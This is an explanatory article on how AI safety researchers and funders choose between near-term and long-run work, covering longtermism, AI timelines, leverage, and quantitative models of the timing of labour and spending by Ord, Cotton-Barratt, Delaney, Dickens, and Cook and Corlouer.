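# Planning horizons in AI safety: work for the next five years or for the long run

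## What the choice of horizon means

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, including a loss of human control over them. Much of it prepares for systems that do not exist yet, and nobody knows when they will arrive. Researchers, funders and students therefore have to decide how far ahead to aim. Some projects help within months. Others, such as founding a research field, may achieve more but take many years, and they may achieve very little if dangerous systems arrive first.

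A master's student in artificial intelligence at the University of Amsterdam described the choice in a forum post, *How should my timelines influence my career choice?* With a year of study left, the student had planned to apply for safety-relevant PhDs and then become a research scientist at a safety organisation. But because of recent progress, they now saw even odds of human-level machine intelligence within 15 years. Engineering looked more attractive than before, because it would take far less training than a PhD of four to five years. The student enjoyed research more, but wanted to know how valuable an engineer in one year would be compared with a researcher in five or six, and which would matter more in the last years before human-level machines. The forecast is old now, but students still face the same choice.

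### Two senses of "long-term"

People in this debate use "long-term" to mean either a moral concern for people who will live far in the future or a preference for work that takes a long time to produce results.

The moral view is called longtermism. The philosopher William MacAskill defined it in a reply to Scott Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022) as the view that people should do much more than they do now to protect the interests of future generations. Strong longtermism makes this the key moral priority of our time. Neither definition fixes a date for action. Alexander pointed out that AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, counted as a central longtermist cause even though the danger might fall on people already alive. At the time, the average biosecurity project that longtermist funds supported aimed to prevent pandemics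 within the next 10 to 30 years. Alexander thought someone who cared only about the coming century would nearly always choose the same projects as a longtermist, with exceptions such as efforts to raise economic growth by a tiny amount that compounds over many centuries.

MacAskill thought this agreement was fragile. If AI progress slowed for a decade and the near-term danger seemed to shrink, people who had joined only because of that danger would have no particular reason to look for the next-best way to help future generations. If he is right, the moral view affects what people do after a forecast fails more than what they do this year.

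A person can be a longtermist and still work only on the five-year window, the period from now to about the end of 2031. If they think that very powerful AI will probably arrive in that window and settle much of what happens afterwards, the most useful thing they can do for people in the year 12,000 may be to have a safety test ready in 2028. Conversely, someone who cares only about people alive today, but expects such AI in 2045, has good reason to spend six years on a doctorate.

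80,000 Hours' *The emerging school of patient longtermism* (2020) describes a position that combines the two senses. Patient longtermists accept the moral view and add the factual claim that the present is not an unusually urgent time. They therefore expect the crucial moment for action to come later, and would not give priority to alignment work today. A patient longtermist who came to expect powerful AI by 2030 would have to stop being patient, without needing to change any of their values.

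### Timelines, payoff times and leverage

The term "powerful AI" is too vague for planning. Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change the world on the scale of a civilisation, but authors put the threshold in different places. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses the full automation of AI R&D, when AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. It calls arrival by the end of 2027 a short timeline, by the end of 2035 a medium one and by the end of 2045 a long one. In his conversation with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described scenarios for AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, ranging from arrival by 2029 to a plateau that lasts for decades. Two people who both say they have "short timelines" may therefore disagree by several years or have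 different events in mind.

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a stated threshold is reached, and a single year is a poor substitute for it. Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, illustrates this with a forecast from Metaculus, a site that pools predictions. In early 2023, the forecast's median date for artificial general intelligence was July 2027, but it gave only a 7 percent chance to 2027 and a 41 percent chance to dates after January 2029. Anyone who planned only for 2027 would have ignored most of the probability.

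For planning, the useful number from such a distribution is the survival probability, the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by a given date. It starts near 1 and can only fall as the date moves further out.

A project's payoff time is how long it takes to have its main effect. This can be much longer than the time anyone spends working on it. A lecturer may spend one year on a new course whose students publish their first useful research five years later. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney places policy work inside AI companies at the fast end, since it can matter even on very short timelines. Forethought's example at the slow end is supporting candidates for state office, who may need years to reach more influential posts.

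Direct work is work on the risk itself, such as safety research or a specific policy. Capacity building increases the amount or quality of direct work that people can do later. Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), written for the Global Priorities Project, divides much of capacity building into self-improvement, such as a degree, and growth, such as recruitment or investment. Ord guessed that one early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later labour.

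Capacity building can produce results quickly, and some direct work is slow. Todd told Qureshi that people without a background in AI can move into some policy and operations roles in a couple of months, so recruiting them is capacity building that can produce results quickly. Some direct research may take decades because it is serial, meaning that its stages must be done in order and extra people or money cannot shorten it much. Ord compares this to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before they start on the next. Four such stages of three years each would take twelve years whether ten people worked on them or a thousand. It is uncertain how much safety research is serial. Ord was less sure of this factor than of any other on his list, and the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

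The last term is leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be the true one. Forethought treats leverage separately from the probability of that timeline. It can be reasonable to aim at a scenario one does not expect if the leverage there is high enough. Suppose someone gives early arrival a 20 percent chance but thinks their work would do five times as much good in that case as it would if arrival were late. Early arrival contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the expected value of their work, and late arrival contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

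One common reason for such differences is neglectedness, or how little total effort a problem will receive before a solution is needed. If advanced AI arrives early, other people have less time to join in. Leverage also depends on who is doing the work. A senior government official is better placed than a new graduate to have influence this year, which is why Todd told Qureshi that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline.

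### A formula for comparing projects

With these terms the basic comparison fits on one line:

value = benefit if in time × probability that transformative AI has not arrived before the payoff time × leverage

In symbols, V = b × S(T) × L, where b is the benefit of a project that finishes in time, T is its payoff time, S(T) is the survival probability at T, and L is leverage. If leverage differs between timelines, L is its average over those in which the project finishes in time.

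In an invented example, a researcher can devote one year of effort to either of two projects. Project A tests the safeguards on an existing AI system and yields 1 unit of benefit after one year. Project B sets up a training programme and yields 3 units after six years, when its graduates have become productive. If leverage is 1 throughout, which project is better depends entirely on the forecast.

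| Forecast | Survival to year 1 | Survival to year 6 | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later arrival | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 2.25 |
| Earlier arrival | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The training programme wins by more than two to one under the first forecast, but the safeguard tests win by a smaller margin under the second.

Project B is better when 3 × S(6) is greater than 1 × S(1), or equivalently when S(6) divided by S(1) is greater than one third. That ratio is the chance that the five years after the first will pass without transformative AI, given that the first year did. It is 0.79 under the first forecast and 0.25 under the second. If the annual chance of arrival were constant over those five years, the two projects would be equally valuable at just under 20 percent a year. Project B, which has three times the benefit, is the better choice for a researcher who thinks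 the annual chance is lower than that.

Suppose that, instead of having equal leverage in all worlds, work counts k times as much if transformative AI arrives between year one and year six as it does if AI arrives later. The first forecast gives a 20 percent chance of arrival in that interval and a 75 percent chance of later arrival, so A is worth 0.20k + 0.75 while B stays at 2.25. A is worth more than B only if k exceeds 7.5. Under the second forecast, A is worth 0.45k + 0.15 and B is worth 0.45, so the two are equal when k is two thirds, and B is worth more below that. Changing the decision would therefore take a very strong claim about leverage under the first forecast, but only a fairly modest one under the second.

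The formula's main simplification is to assume that work finished after the threshold has no value. Lawsen made the same assumption when he assessed a PhD, which he treated as a six-year delay to a whole career. He found that the PhD would be worthwhile if it slightly more than doubled a person's later impact. He also thought that work after the threshold was very unlikely to be totally useless.

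The invented example is sensitive to this. Suppose late work keeps a fraction r of its value. Under the second forecast, A is then worth 0.60 + 0.40r and B is worth 0.45 + 2.55r, and the two are equal when r is about 0.07. If late work keeps even a tenth of its value, the training programme is the better choice under both forecasts. The value of r depends on the threshold. An AI system that matches skilled office workers would leave plenty for safety researchers to do, but one that had already escaped human control might leave nothing. A project finished a month before transformative AI could also be too late, because governments and companies may make the decisions that matter most some time before the threshold.

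A second simplification is that each project delivers all its benefits at once, which real work seldom does. Lawsen objected to treating a PhD as pure delay because doctoral students produce research along the way. He cited Collin Burns, who published a notable paper in the second year of his doctorate. The example above also assumes that each project takes one year of labour. If B took the researcher all six years, a fair comparison would add the value of the researcher's other five years of work to A's.

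### What the evidence has to supply

To apply the formula to a real decision, a person needs a probability distribution over arrival dates for a stated threshold. Those dates depend partly on policy. Pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier AI development to gain time, would raise the survival probability at every later date and so favour slow projects. Payoff times are easier to check because finished safety projects have known dates. Leverage is harder to check because only one timeline will come true, and nobody will observe how much good the same effort would have done in the others.

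The formula also scores each project on its own, so it cannot show whether one kind of work crowds out the other. It does for one researcher with one year, but for the field as a whole the question is open. Forethought notes that direct work aimed at short timelines also builds a research community, which could turn to other problems if transformative AI came later than expected. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a balanced portfolio across time frames. It also gives a reason for leaning towards near-term risks, which is that only people working now can act on them, while others can deal with later risks. That reasoning holds for work that can wait, but Forethought cautions that some work that is valuable on long timelines cannot be delayed without some loss. If transformative AI arrives in 2040 and a line of research needs twelve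 years of sequential work, somebody has to begin it by 2028.

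## Arguments and a first model of when safety work counts most

An hour of safety work can be worth far more in one year than in another. In his 2014 essay on the timing of labour, Ord gave several reasons for this and drew practical advice from them. He was writing about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. He thought people who wanted to reduce it should spend more of the following decade building capacity and choosing the right direction, and leave more of the direct research for the decades after that.

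### Ord's case for capacity first

Ord's reason for delaying direct work is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help against it. He imagines a researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might discover that another risk was more serious, that she had worked on an unimportant part of the AI problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more than research. She could have achieved more by waiting until she knew more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, partly because later researchers would have better tools.

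Other work gains from an early start. One example is course setting, which means checking whether a whole effort is heading in the right direction and changing it if not. If a movement is training specialists for the wrong risk, every year before the correction adds more people with the wrong training. Another example is self-improvement, because it brings benefits in all the years that remain afterwards. Ord applied this to organisations too, for which lowering the chance of collapse is a particularly important improvement.

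Investment and recruitment can both compound. Ord estimated that money invested at a few percent a year after inflation would buy about twice as much labour two or three decades later. Recruitment can grow faster, by double-digit percentages a year, then level off once the people who are easiest to reach have joined. He also warned that growing too fast could change a movement's core values or make it more likely to fall apart.

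Ord's advice depends on people being able to redirect general resources. If AI turns out to be the wrong risk to focus on, or policy matters more than research, then money, political influence and supporters are still useful, but ten years of highly specific research may not be. Nearsightedness therefore reduces the value of capacity building much less than that of direct work.

Ord also needed a forecast. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group where he worked, had surveyed 174 experts. Their median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup drawn from the "Top 100" AI researchers. That left 25 to 35 years before most of the AI risk, which was long enough for recruits to find more recruits and for researchers to learn what the problem looked like. Ord thought that labour spent on growth or course setting could plausibly be ten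 times as valuable as usual. If this guess and his guess about specific research share a baseline, an hour of recruitment in 2014 was worth a hundred hours of specific research that year. He had no data behind either guess.

He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible, give the subject academic standing, or help with fundraising and recruitment. He valued this research for its effect on later work.

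The forecast arrival of powerful AI is now much closer, which matters for the advice. In 2026 Ord told Robert Wiblin that his median date for AI powerful enough to take over the world or at least double the pace of science was 2038. That is close to the surveyed median of 2040, but it is now 12 years away instead of 26. He also said he could not rule out arrival within nine months. He advised governments to hedge against early arrival while also building institutions, treaties and technical approaches that might take many years.

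### Cotton-Barratt's reply

Ord added a note to the end of his essay after a colleague, Owen Cotton-Barratt, pointed out "a major additional reason" for doing direct work early. Cotton-Barratt developed the point into two explicit models in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He assumed that nobody knows when a risk will arrive, that extra work on a problem has diminishing returns, and that more people will work on AI safety in future. If AI comes early, the field will have done little work by then, so each additional piece of work makes more difference.

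To turn this into a formula, we need to know how fast returns diminish. For a problem whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to within a factor of a thousand, the Global Priorities Project proposed treating each order of magnitude in the plausible range as about equally likely. If a problem might need anything from one researcher-year to a million, then ten researcher-years give a one in six chance of solving it, a hundred give two in six, and a thousand give three in six. Every tenfold increase adds one sixth, but going from one researcher-year to ten takes 9 more researcher-years, while going from a hundred to a thousand takes 900 more.

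Cotton-Barratt wrote this as a rule that expected benefit is proportional to the logarithm of the resources invested (R), plus a constant. The slope of log R is 1/R, so the value of one more unit of work is inversely proportional to the total work the problem will receive before the deadline.

He then compared AI that arrives soon (S) with AI that arrives later (L). By "soon" he meant roughly human-level AI within 20 years, or by about 2035, and by "later" he meant 20 to 70 years away. The value of one extra unit of work on a scenario is v = p × n / r, where p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant present work will prove to be, and r is the total relevant work before the deadline. Dividing one scenario by the other gives

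v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

People may also be more uncertain about the difficulty of one problem than the other, but Cotton-Barratt left this out because it changes little. If the plausible range covered six orders of magnitude for one problem and three for the other, the answer would change by only a factor of two.

This direct-value model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. Ord's whole case for capacity building was that it does have such an effect, so Cotton-Barratt built a growth model that makes the opposite assumption. In the growth model, the total work on each problem grows exponentially and all the growth comes from work already done. If someone raises the total so far by 1 percent, it stays 1 percent higher for ever. Under logarithmic returns, a 1 percent increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whatever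 the size of the total, so the deadline no longer matters. What matters is how large a percentage one unit of work adds today, and that depends on h, the work already done:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people estimated the probabilities after a discussion. He also collected five estimates of each of the other ratios, made without a discussion.

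| Ratio | What it compares | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | probability of AI soon, relative to later | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| n(S)/n(L) | relevance of present work to AI soon, relative to later | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| r(L)/r(S) | total work before the deadline if AI comes later, relative to soon | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| h(L)/h(S) | work already done for AI later, relative to soon | 1 | 3 | 10 |

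With the medians, the direct-value model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on early arrival is worth about three times as much as extra work on late arrival. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so extra work on late arrival is worth about 1.5 times as much as extra work on early arrival.

Cotton-Barratt meant the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. Which one is closer depends on why the field grows. If it grows because its members train students and persuade colleagues, early work leads to more work later, and the growth model is a fair approximation. If it grows because AI products alarm the public and governments respond, the growth would have happened without the early work, and the direct-value model is closer. The growth model also assumes exponential growth continues until the deadline. Cotton-Barratt thought this assumption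 unrealistic and biased towards late arrival, and Ord had already said that movements level off.

Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither scenario outweighed the other by several orders of magnitude, so a very good opportunity in one would often be better than a typical opportunity in the other. He favoured a portfolio of separate efforts, with somewhat more attention to early arrival than it then received. This was partly because few people want to spend twenty years preparing for a scenario with a 1 percent chance, when they will almost certainly look as if they wasted their time.

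### How easily the answer changes

The estimates behind these medians vary widely. If every ratio takes its lowest estimate, the direct-value model gives 0.12, which makes work on late arrival about eight times as valuable as work on early arrival. If every ratio takes its highest, the model gives 153 in favour of early arrival. The growth model's results range from 0.17 to 17. Perhaps no single person gave all the lowest or all the highest estimates, but changing one ratio is enough to reverse which arrival time each model favours. In the direct-value model, replacing the median of 10 for total work with the lowest estimate, 1.4, reduces the result from 3.3 to 0.46. In the growth model, replacing the median of 3 for past work with the second-highest estimate, 6.5, raises the result from 0.66 to 1.4.

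How likely early arrival must be to deserve priority depends on the model. At the median estimates, the direct-value model gives early arrival 15 times the leverage, so it deserves priority if its probability is above about 6 percent. The growth model gives it three times the leverage, which raises the threshold to 25 percent. (Both thresholds leave aside worlds where AI takes more than 70 years, as Cotton-Barratt did.) The models disagree because the median estimate of the odds corresponds to a probability of 18 percent, which is between the two thresholds. Anyone who now puts the probability of arrival by 2035 above 25 percent would favour the early scenario under both models, provided the other ratios have stayed the same.

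r(S) has probably risen since 2015, because people have done a lot of safety work since then, much of it aimed at systems like those that exist now. If r(L) stays fixed, every doubling of r(S) halves the advantage of early arrival, so the neglectedness argument weakens as people act on it.

The result also depends on how fast returns diminish, as Cotton-Barratt himself pointed out. If the value of an extra unit of effort is inversely proportional to the square root of total effort, rather than to total effort itself, the factor of 10 shrinks to about 3.2. The direct-value result then drops from 3.3 to 1.04, almost a tie.

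Nobody knows how much total effort, r, there will be. Cotton-Barratt noted that the model therefore needs the average of 1/r, which is not the same as 1 divided by the average of r. If a late-arrival world is equally likely to see 100 researcher-years of work or 10,000, the average is 5,050, but the average of 1/r is about 25 times larger than 1/5,050, because the world with little work accounts for almost all of it. Late arrival could follow a slump in AI during which funders lost interest in safety, and in that case a person who had kept working would matter a great deal.

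Cotton-Barratt's "soon" meant 20 years, so his figures cannot directly support a plan for the next five. He said the cut-off was somewhat arbitrary and that others could move it without changing the structure. For a five-year window, the critical quantity is the ratio of the work the field would do in 20 years to the work it would do in 5. If effort stays constant, the ratio is 4. If effort grows by 10 percent a year, the ratio is about 9, and at 25 percent it is about 42. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, from which much of the field has come, at 10 to 25 percent a year, but cites this as a reason to favour longer timelines, because people who recruit and invest now will have more resources later. Both uses are legitimate, and the disagreement is again about whether one person's work today causes some of that growth.

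Trevor Levin's *Timelines to what?* (2026) applies leverage to windows of about four years. Levin asks when people will make the most important decisions about AI, and borrows rough estimates from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt: 15 percent of the total importance falls before 2029, 25 percent in 2029–2032, 20 percent in 2033–2036 and 40 percent after that. He then multiplies the value of work by three for scenarios before 2029 and by one third for scenarios after 2036, because he considers the earlier scenarios more neglected and thinks people can plan more precisely for the near term. This raises the share before 2029 from 15 to about 44 percent.

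His test case is a two-year master's degree that starts in January 2027 and makes a policy worker 40 percent more effective until the end of 2036. Without the leverage weights, the degree comes out slightly ahead, scoring 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 against 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 for going straight to work. With the weights, going straight to work comes out ahead by 87 to 61. Levin admits that his multipliers may be totally wrong, since he adapted them from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey. But any multiplier above 1.2 for the years before 2029, not just one of three, would favor going straight to work. The result depends just as much on the gain from the degree, and with Levin's own weights a degree that doubled the person's effectiveness would break even.

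### Delaney's considerations

Two of the reasons for favouring short timelines in Delaney's 2026 list correspond to terms in Cotton-Barratt's first formula. Neglectedness is the ratio r. Delaney adds that the world is not taking a near-term intelligence explosion (a very rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself) very seriously, so those who do have outsized influence. That advantage will shrink as governments and the public pay attention, even if timelines are short.

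The ratio n represents predictability. People can make better guesses about which companies, methods and governments will matter in 2028 than in 2045. Ord calls this nearsightedness and used it to argue for waiting, while Delaney uses it to argue for prioritizing short timelines. The two uses are compatible. Waiting for a better view makes sense if the danger is certainly decades away, but if it might come early or late, specific work done now will fit the early case better.

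Some of Delaney's reasons for favouring longer timelines apply only to certain people or projects. Many people in AI safety are at the start of their careers and will have more influence in ten years than today. Delaney concludes that high-school students should focus on longer timelines and that staff at frontier AI companies or in key government posts should focus on very short ones, even if they all believe the same forecast. He also suggests that the Trump administration may be unusually unwilling to listen to advocates of AI safety regulation. This is a reason to focus on scenarios in which the decisive American legislation comes after the presidential term ends in January 2029. It gives little reason to favour 2045 over 2030, and it hardly affects someone who does technical research or works on safety policy inside a company.

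Delaney's point about flourishing futures depends on values as well as facts. Someone who thinks that most of what is at stake lies in the best possible futures may prefer to work on longer timelines, because societies would have more time to prepare for an intelligence explosion and manage it wisely. But he also notes that autocracies, and China in particular, may be more likely to lead AI development if it takes longer, which would make those futures worth less. Without estimates of both effects, it is unclear whether the argument favors working on longer timelines.

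Delaney thinks the reasons for favouring shorter timelines are a bit stronger, and tentatively suggests aiming at the 30th percentile, the date by which a person gives transformative AI a 30 percent chance of having arrived. For someone who expects a constant 6 percent chance each year, the median is about 2038, close to Ord's, and the 30th percentile is about 2032, just outside the five-year window. Delaney calls the suggestion very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh the effects of their actions across all timelines.

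### Why optimists and pessimists choose differently

Two more items on Delaney's list seem to contradict each other. "Firefighting" means working where the danger is greatest. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall will probably find most of the danger in unusually short timelines, when nobody has had time to prepare, and should focus there. "Playing to your outs", a phrase from card games, means planning for the situations where you can still win. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely will find most of the remaining hope in long timelines, and should focus on those.

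Both follow from one assumption about how effort affects the chance of success, called the logistic success curve. It is shaped like a stretched S. If x measures how well prepared the world is relative to how hard the problem is, the chance of success is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and the slope of the curve, which is the gain from a small improvement in x, is s × (1 − s). The slope is greatest at even odds, where it is 0.25. At a 1 percent or a 99 percent chance of success it is about 0.01, so the same improvement achieves only one twenty-fifth as much. When the outcome is nearly settled either way, extra work hardly changes it.

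In an example with invented numbers, an optimist expects success in 60 percent of short-timeline worlds and 95 percent of long-timeline worlds, while a pessimist expects it in 1 percent and 20 percent.

| | Chance of success | Slope | Slope divided by total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist, short timeline | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Optimist, long timeline | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| Pessimist, short timeline | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
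| Pessimist, long timeline | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.016 |

If we consider only the slope, the optimist gets five times as much from a given improvement in short timelines as in long ones, while the pessimist gets 16 times as much from it in long timelines. They could therefore agree on how good a research project is and still disagree about whether to do it for short or long timelines.

The last column adds neglectedness, because an extra researcher improves x by less if thousands are already at work. If x rises with the logarithm of effort, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, the value of one more unit of effort is proportional to s(1 − s) divided by total effort. The table uses his median estimate that there would be ten times as much work with a late arrival. The optimist's preference for short timelines then grows from 5 to 1 to about 50 to 1. The pessimist's preference for long timelines shrinks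 from 16 to 1 to 1.6 to 1, and it would disappear if they thought short timelines were twice as likely as long ones. So pessimism alone is a weaker reason for long-run work than it seems from the curve, unless the pessimist also expects the field to stay small or thinks short timelines are unlikely.

Cotton-Barratt's simpler formula, which assumes logarithmic returns, fits the middle of the S-curve fairly well but not its flat ends. The Global Priorities Project gives the example of a task that includes a predictable, repetitive part of difficulty 1,000. Every plausible difficulty for the whole task is then above 1,000, so fewer than 1,000 units of work have no chance of success. If AI safety contains such a part and short timelines leave time for only 300 units of work, the 301st unit achieves nothing, however neglected the problem is. Someone who believes this has a much stronger reason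 to stop working on scenarios with very short timelines, or to work on gaining more time, than someone who only thinks success is unlikely.

### Short-timeline work now, long-timeline work later

The remaining reason on Delaney's list is option value. Someone who prepares for AI to arrive early can change to a longer plan if it doesn't, but someone who prepares for late arrival gets no second chance if AI comes early. Some people turn this into a simple rule of doing short-timeline work now and long-timeline work later, if AI has still not arrived.

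The rule works for tasks that take little time and lose nothing by waiting. For example, a survey of AI companies' policies in 2040 is best done close to 2040. Delaney had already noted an exception for plans such as community building, which take years of sequential work and cannot be rushed at the end.

The loss can be large even if AI arrives late. In the earlier example, the research needs twelve years of serial work. Researchers who start now finish in 2038, but if they first spend five years on short-timeline work, they finish in 2043, which is too late if AI arrives between those dates. In general, waiting lowers the chance of finishing in time by the probability that AI arrives between the two finishing dates. With a constant 6 percent annual chance of arrival, a five-year delay reduces a project's expected value by about 27 percent, whether the project takes three years or twelve.

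Work that compounds can lose still more from delay. If a research community grows by 20 percent a year until growth levels off, founding it five years later means that throughout that growth it is 40 percent of the size it would otherwise have been.

Even so, a 27 percent loss may be worth accepting. A short-timeline project might be worth 1 unit if someone does it now and nothing in five years, while a long-run project has an expected value of V if it starts now. Doing the short-timeline project first yields 1 + 0.73V in total, and doing the long-run project first yields V. The long-run project should come first only if V exceeds about 3.8. A researcher whose two options are roughly equal should therefore follow the rule, unlike one who has an exceptional long-run opportunity.

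The choice is less severe for the field as a whole, because many people can work at the same time. Serial research also needs few people at the start. A field of several hundred researchers could put most of them on the problems of the next five years and still have a dozen begin the work that has to start early.

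## Models of how fast to spend money on AI safety

Unlike research time, money can be saved and invested, so a funder's dollar may become two by 2035. But powerful AI may arrive before the money can do much good. Suppose a fund grows by 5 percent a year, the annual chance of transformative AI is 6 percent, and money left over at that point is worth nothing. A dollar saved for one year is then worth 1.05 × 0.94 = 0.99 dollars in expectation, so saving is slightly worse than spending now. If the fund grew by 20 percent a year, the saved dollar would be worth 1.13 dollars, and saving would be better.

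This calculation leaves out diminishing returns and the fact that some of this year's safety work will be out of date in a few years. Formal models are meant to include these effects.

### The case for saving

Patient philanthropy is the view that donors who care about the future as much as the present can often do more good by investing their money and giving it away later. *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, an 80,000 Hours interview with an economics researcher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, gives the example of a $1,000 donation. Invested at 5 percent a year, it would grow to about $125,000 in 100 years and $17 million in 200.

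Trammell's research considers patient and impatient donors who support the same cause. Because the impatient donors spend early, the patient ones can invest everything, sometimes for a long time. He argues that patient donors should start spending either when they have grown so rich relative to the impatient ones that the cause as a whole is spending too slowly, or when a brief opportunity for unusually large long-term impact comes up.

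Short AI timelines weaken the $1,000 example. If transformative AI has a constant 6 percent chance of arriving each year, the probability that it hasn't arrived after a century is about 0.2 percent. If money is worthless once it arrives, the $125,000 has an expected value of about $260, less than the donor started with. A patient donor with this forecast might also see the next few years as the brief opportunity that justifies spending.

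Giving money away can itself be a form of investment. The forum post *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* points out that the argument for patience favours whatever leaves more resources for later. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety, describes one such grant in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a students' side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The first MATS cohort had 5 fellows, and the programme now takes about 100 at a time, several times a year. Few share portfolios grow that fast, but the letter was listing the funder's successes, so this grant may not be typical.

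### A model in which leftover money matters

Michael Dickens, who writes about philanthropy, built a model to test whether short timelines should make donors spend faster. In the model, donors start with a fixed sum and decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, while the rest earns a market return. They don't know when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive or how much research will make it safe. If they fund enough research before AGI arrives, their benefit is the logarithm of the money they have left. Otherwise, humanity goes extinct and the benefit is zero.

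If the median date for AGI's arrival is 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3 percent of capital a year. Donors should reach that peak within a few decades of the median date and slow down later if AGI still has not arrived. If the median is a century away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year. If it is ten years away, they should spend 5 percent a year for the first decade and 1 to 2 percent after that. The rate never exceeds 5 percent.

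That low ceiling depends on leftover money being valuable. In an earlier draft, the model's donors cared only about avoiding extinction and spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything at once. Dickens thought this made the question trivial, because donors with nothing else to buy will obviously spend heavily on safety. But a donor who expects money to matter little after AGI has reason to take the earlier draft more seriously.

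Dickens also applied the model to labour, replacing investment with recruitment. He assumed that the field had 1 percent of the labour it needed, that recruitment returned 20 percent a year and that the median date was 2050. Under these assumptions, everyone should build capacity until 2050 and only then begin direct research. Ord's advice to build capacity first also relied on high growth.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

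In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a more detailed model and arrived at much higher spending rates. They assume a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk and wants only to maximise the chance that AGI goes well, so leftover money has no value.

The funder has three stocks. Money is M. Research, R, includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence, I, is the degree of control over how others develop AGI, whether through personal contacts or through laws. Each year the funder chooses how much to spend on research (x_R) and on influence (x_I). With Cook's best guesses filled in, the stocks change as follows:

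dM/dt = r(t) × M − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

dI/dt = c(t) × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

The growth rate of unspent money, r(t), starts at 20 percent a year and declines towards 8.5 percent. Research goes out of date slowly, but influence has a half-life of only 2.8 years. People who already have influence find it easier to gain more, so the growth term for influence, I, includes I itself. Competition makes influence harder to gain. The factor c(t), which represents this effect, falls from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02, when a unit of influence costs 50 times as much as in 2015.

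The powers of 0.3 and 0.2 represent diminishing returns, so a large budget cannot easily make up for a late start. Doubling a year's spending adds only 23 percent to that year's new research and 15 percent to its new influence. If we count money in millions and ignore interest and ageing, $1 billion spent in one year produces 1,000^0.3 = 7.9 units of research, while $100 million a year for ten years produces 10 × 100^0.3 = 40 units.

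Research and influence combine into preparedness, P:

P = (γ × R^0.3 + (1 − γ) × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

Here γ is the weight on research. The power of 0.3 in this formula sets how well one stock can replace the other. At 1 they are perfect substitutes, while at large negative values preparedness depends entirely on whichever is scarcer. The chance of success, Q, follows the logistic curve from the previous section, with l × (P − P₀) in place of x. P₀ is the preparedness that gives even odds, and l sets the steepness of the curve. The funder then maximises

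U = ∫ Q(t) × a(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

where a(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t. In words, the funder multiplies the chance of success at each date by the probability that AGI arrives then, and adds up the results. The last factor is a 2 percent annual discount for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. Cook and Corlouer searched for the best spending schedule numerically, a method that does not always find it.

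### The spending rates

They varied the median arrival date and the difficulty of the problem. If AGI arrives immediately, the chance of success is 25 percent in the easy case, 10 percent in the medium case and 4 percent in the hard case. The table gives the best average spending rate for 2022–2030 as a share of capital. The figure in brackets is the increase in U over spending a constant 4 percent a year, split equally between research and influence.

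| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (gain 37.6%) | 18% (gain 18.4%) | 15% (gain 11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (gain 39.3%) | 12% (gain 14.9%) | 10% (gain 12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (gain 12.3%) | 8% (gain 5.85%) | 5% or 6.5% (gain 1.55%) |

The table includes both figures that Cook and Corlouer give for the hard 2050 case. The gains are proportional, so a 15 percent gain would raise a 30 percent chance of success to 34.5 percent.

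Timelines matter most when the problem is hard. A funder who expects AGI by 2030 has no time to save, but one who expects to have several decades starts on the flat bottom of the logistic curve and does better to save until it has enough money to reach the steep part. Gains are also smallest when the problem is hard, because even the best schedule hardly changes the outcome on the flat part of the curve.

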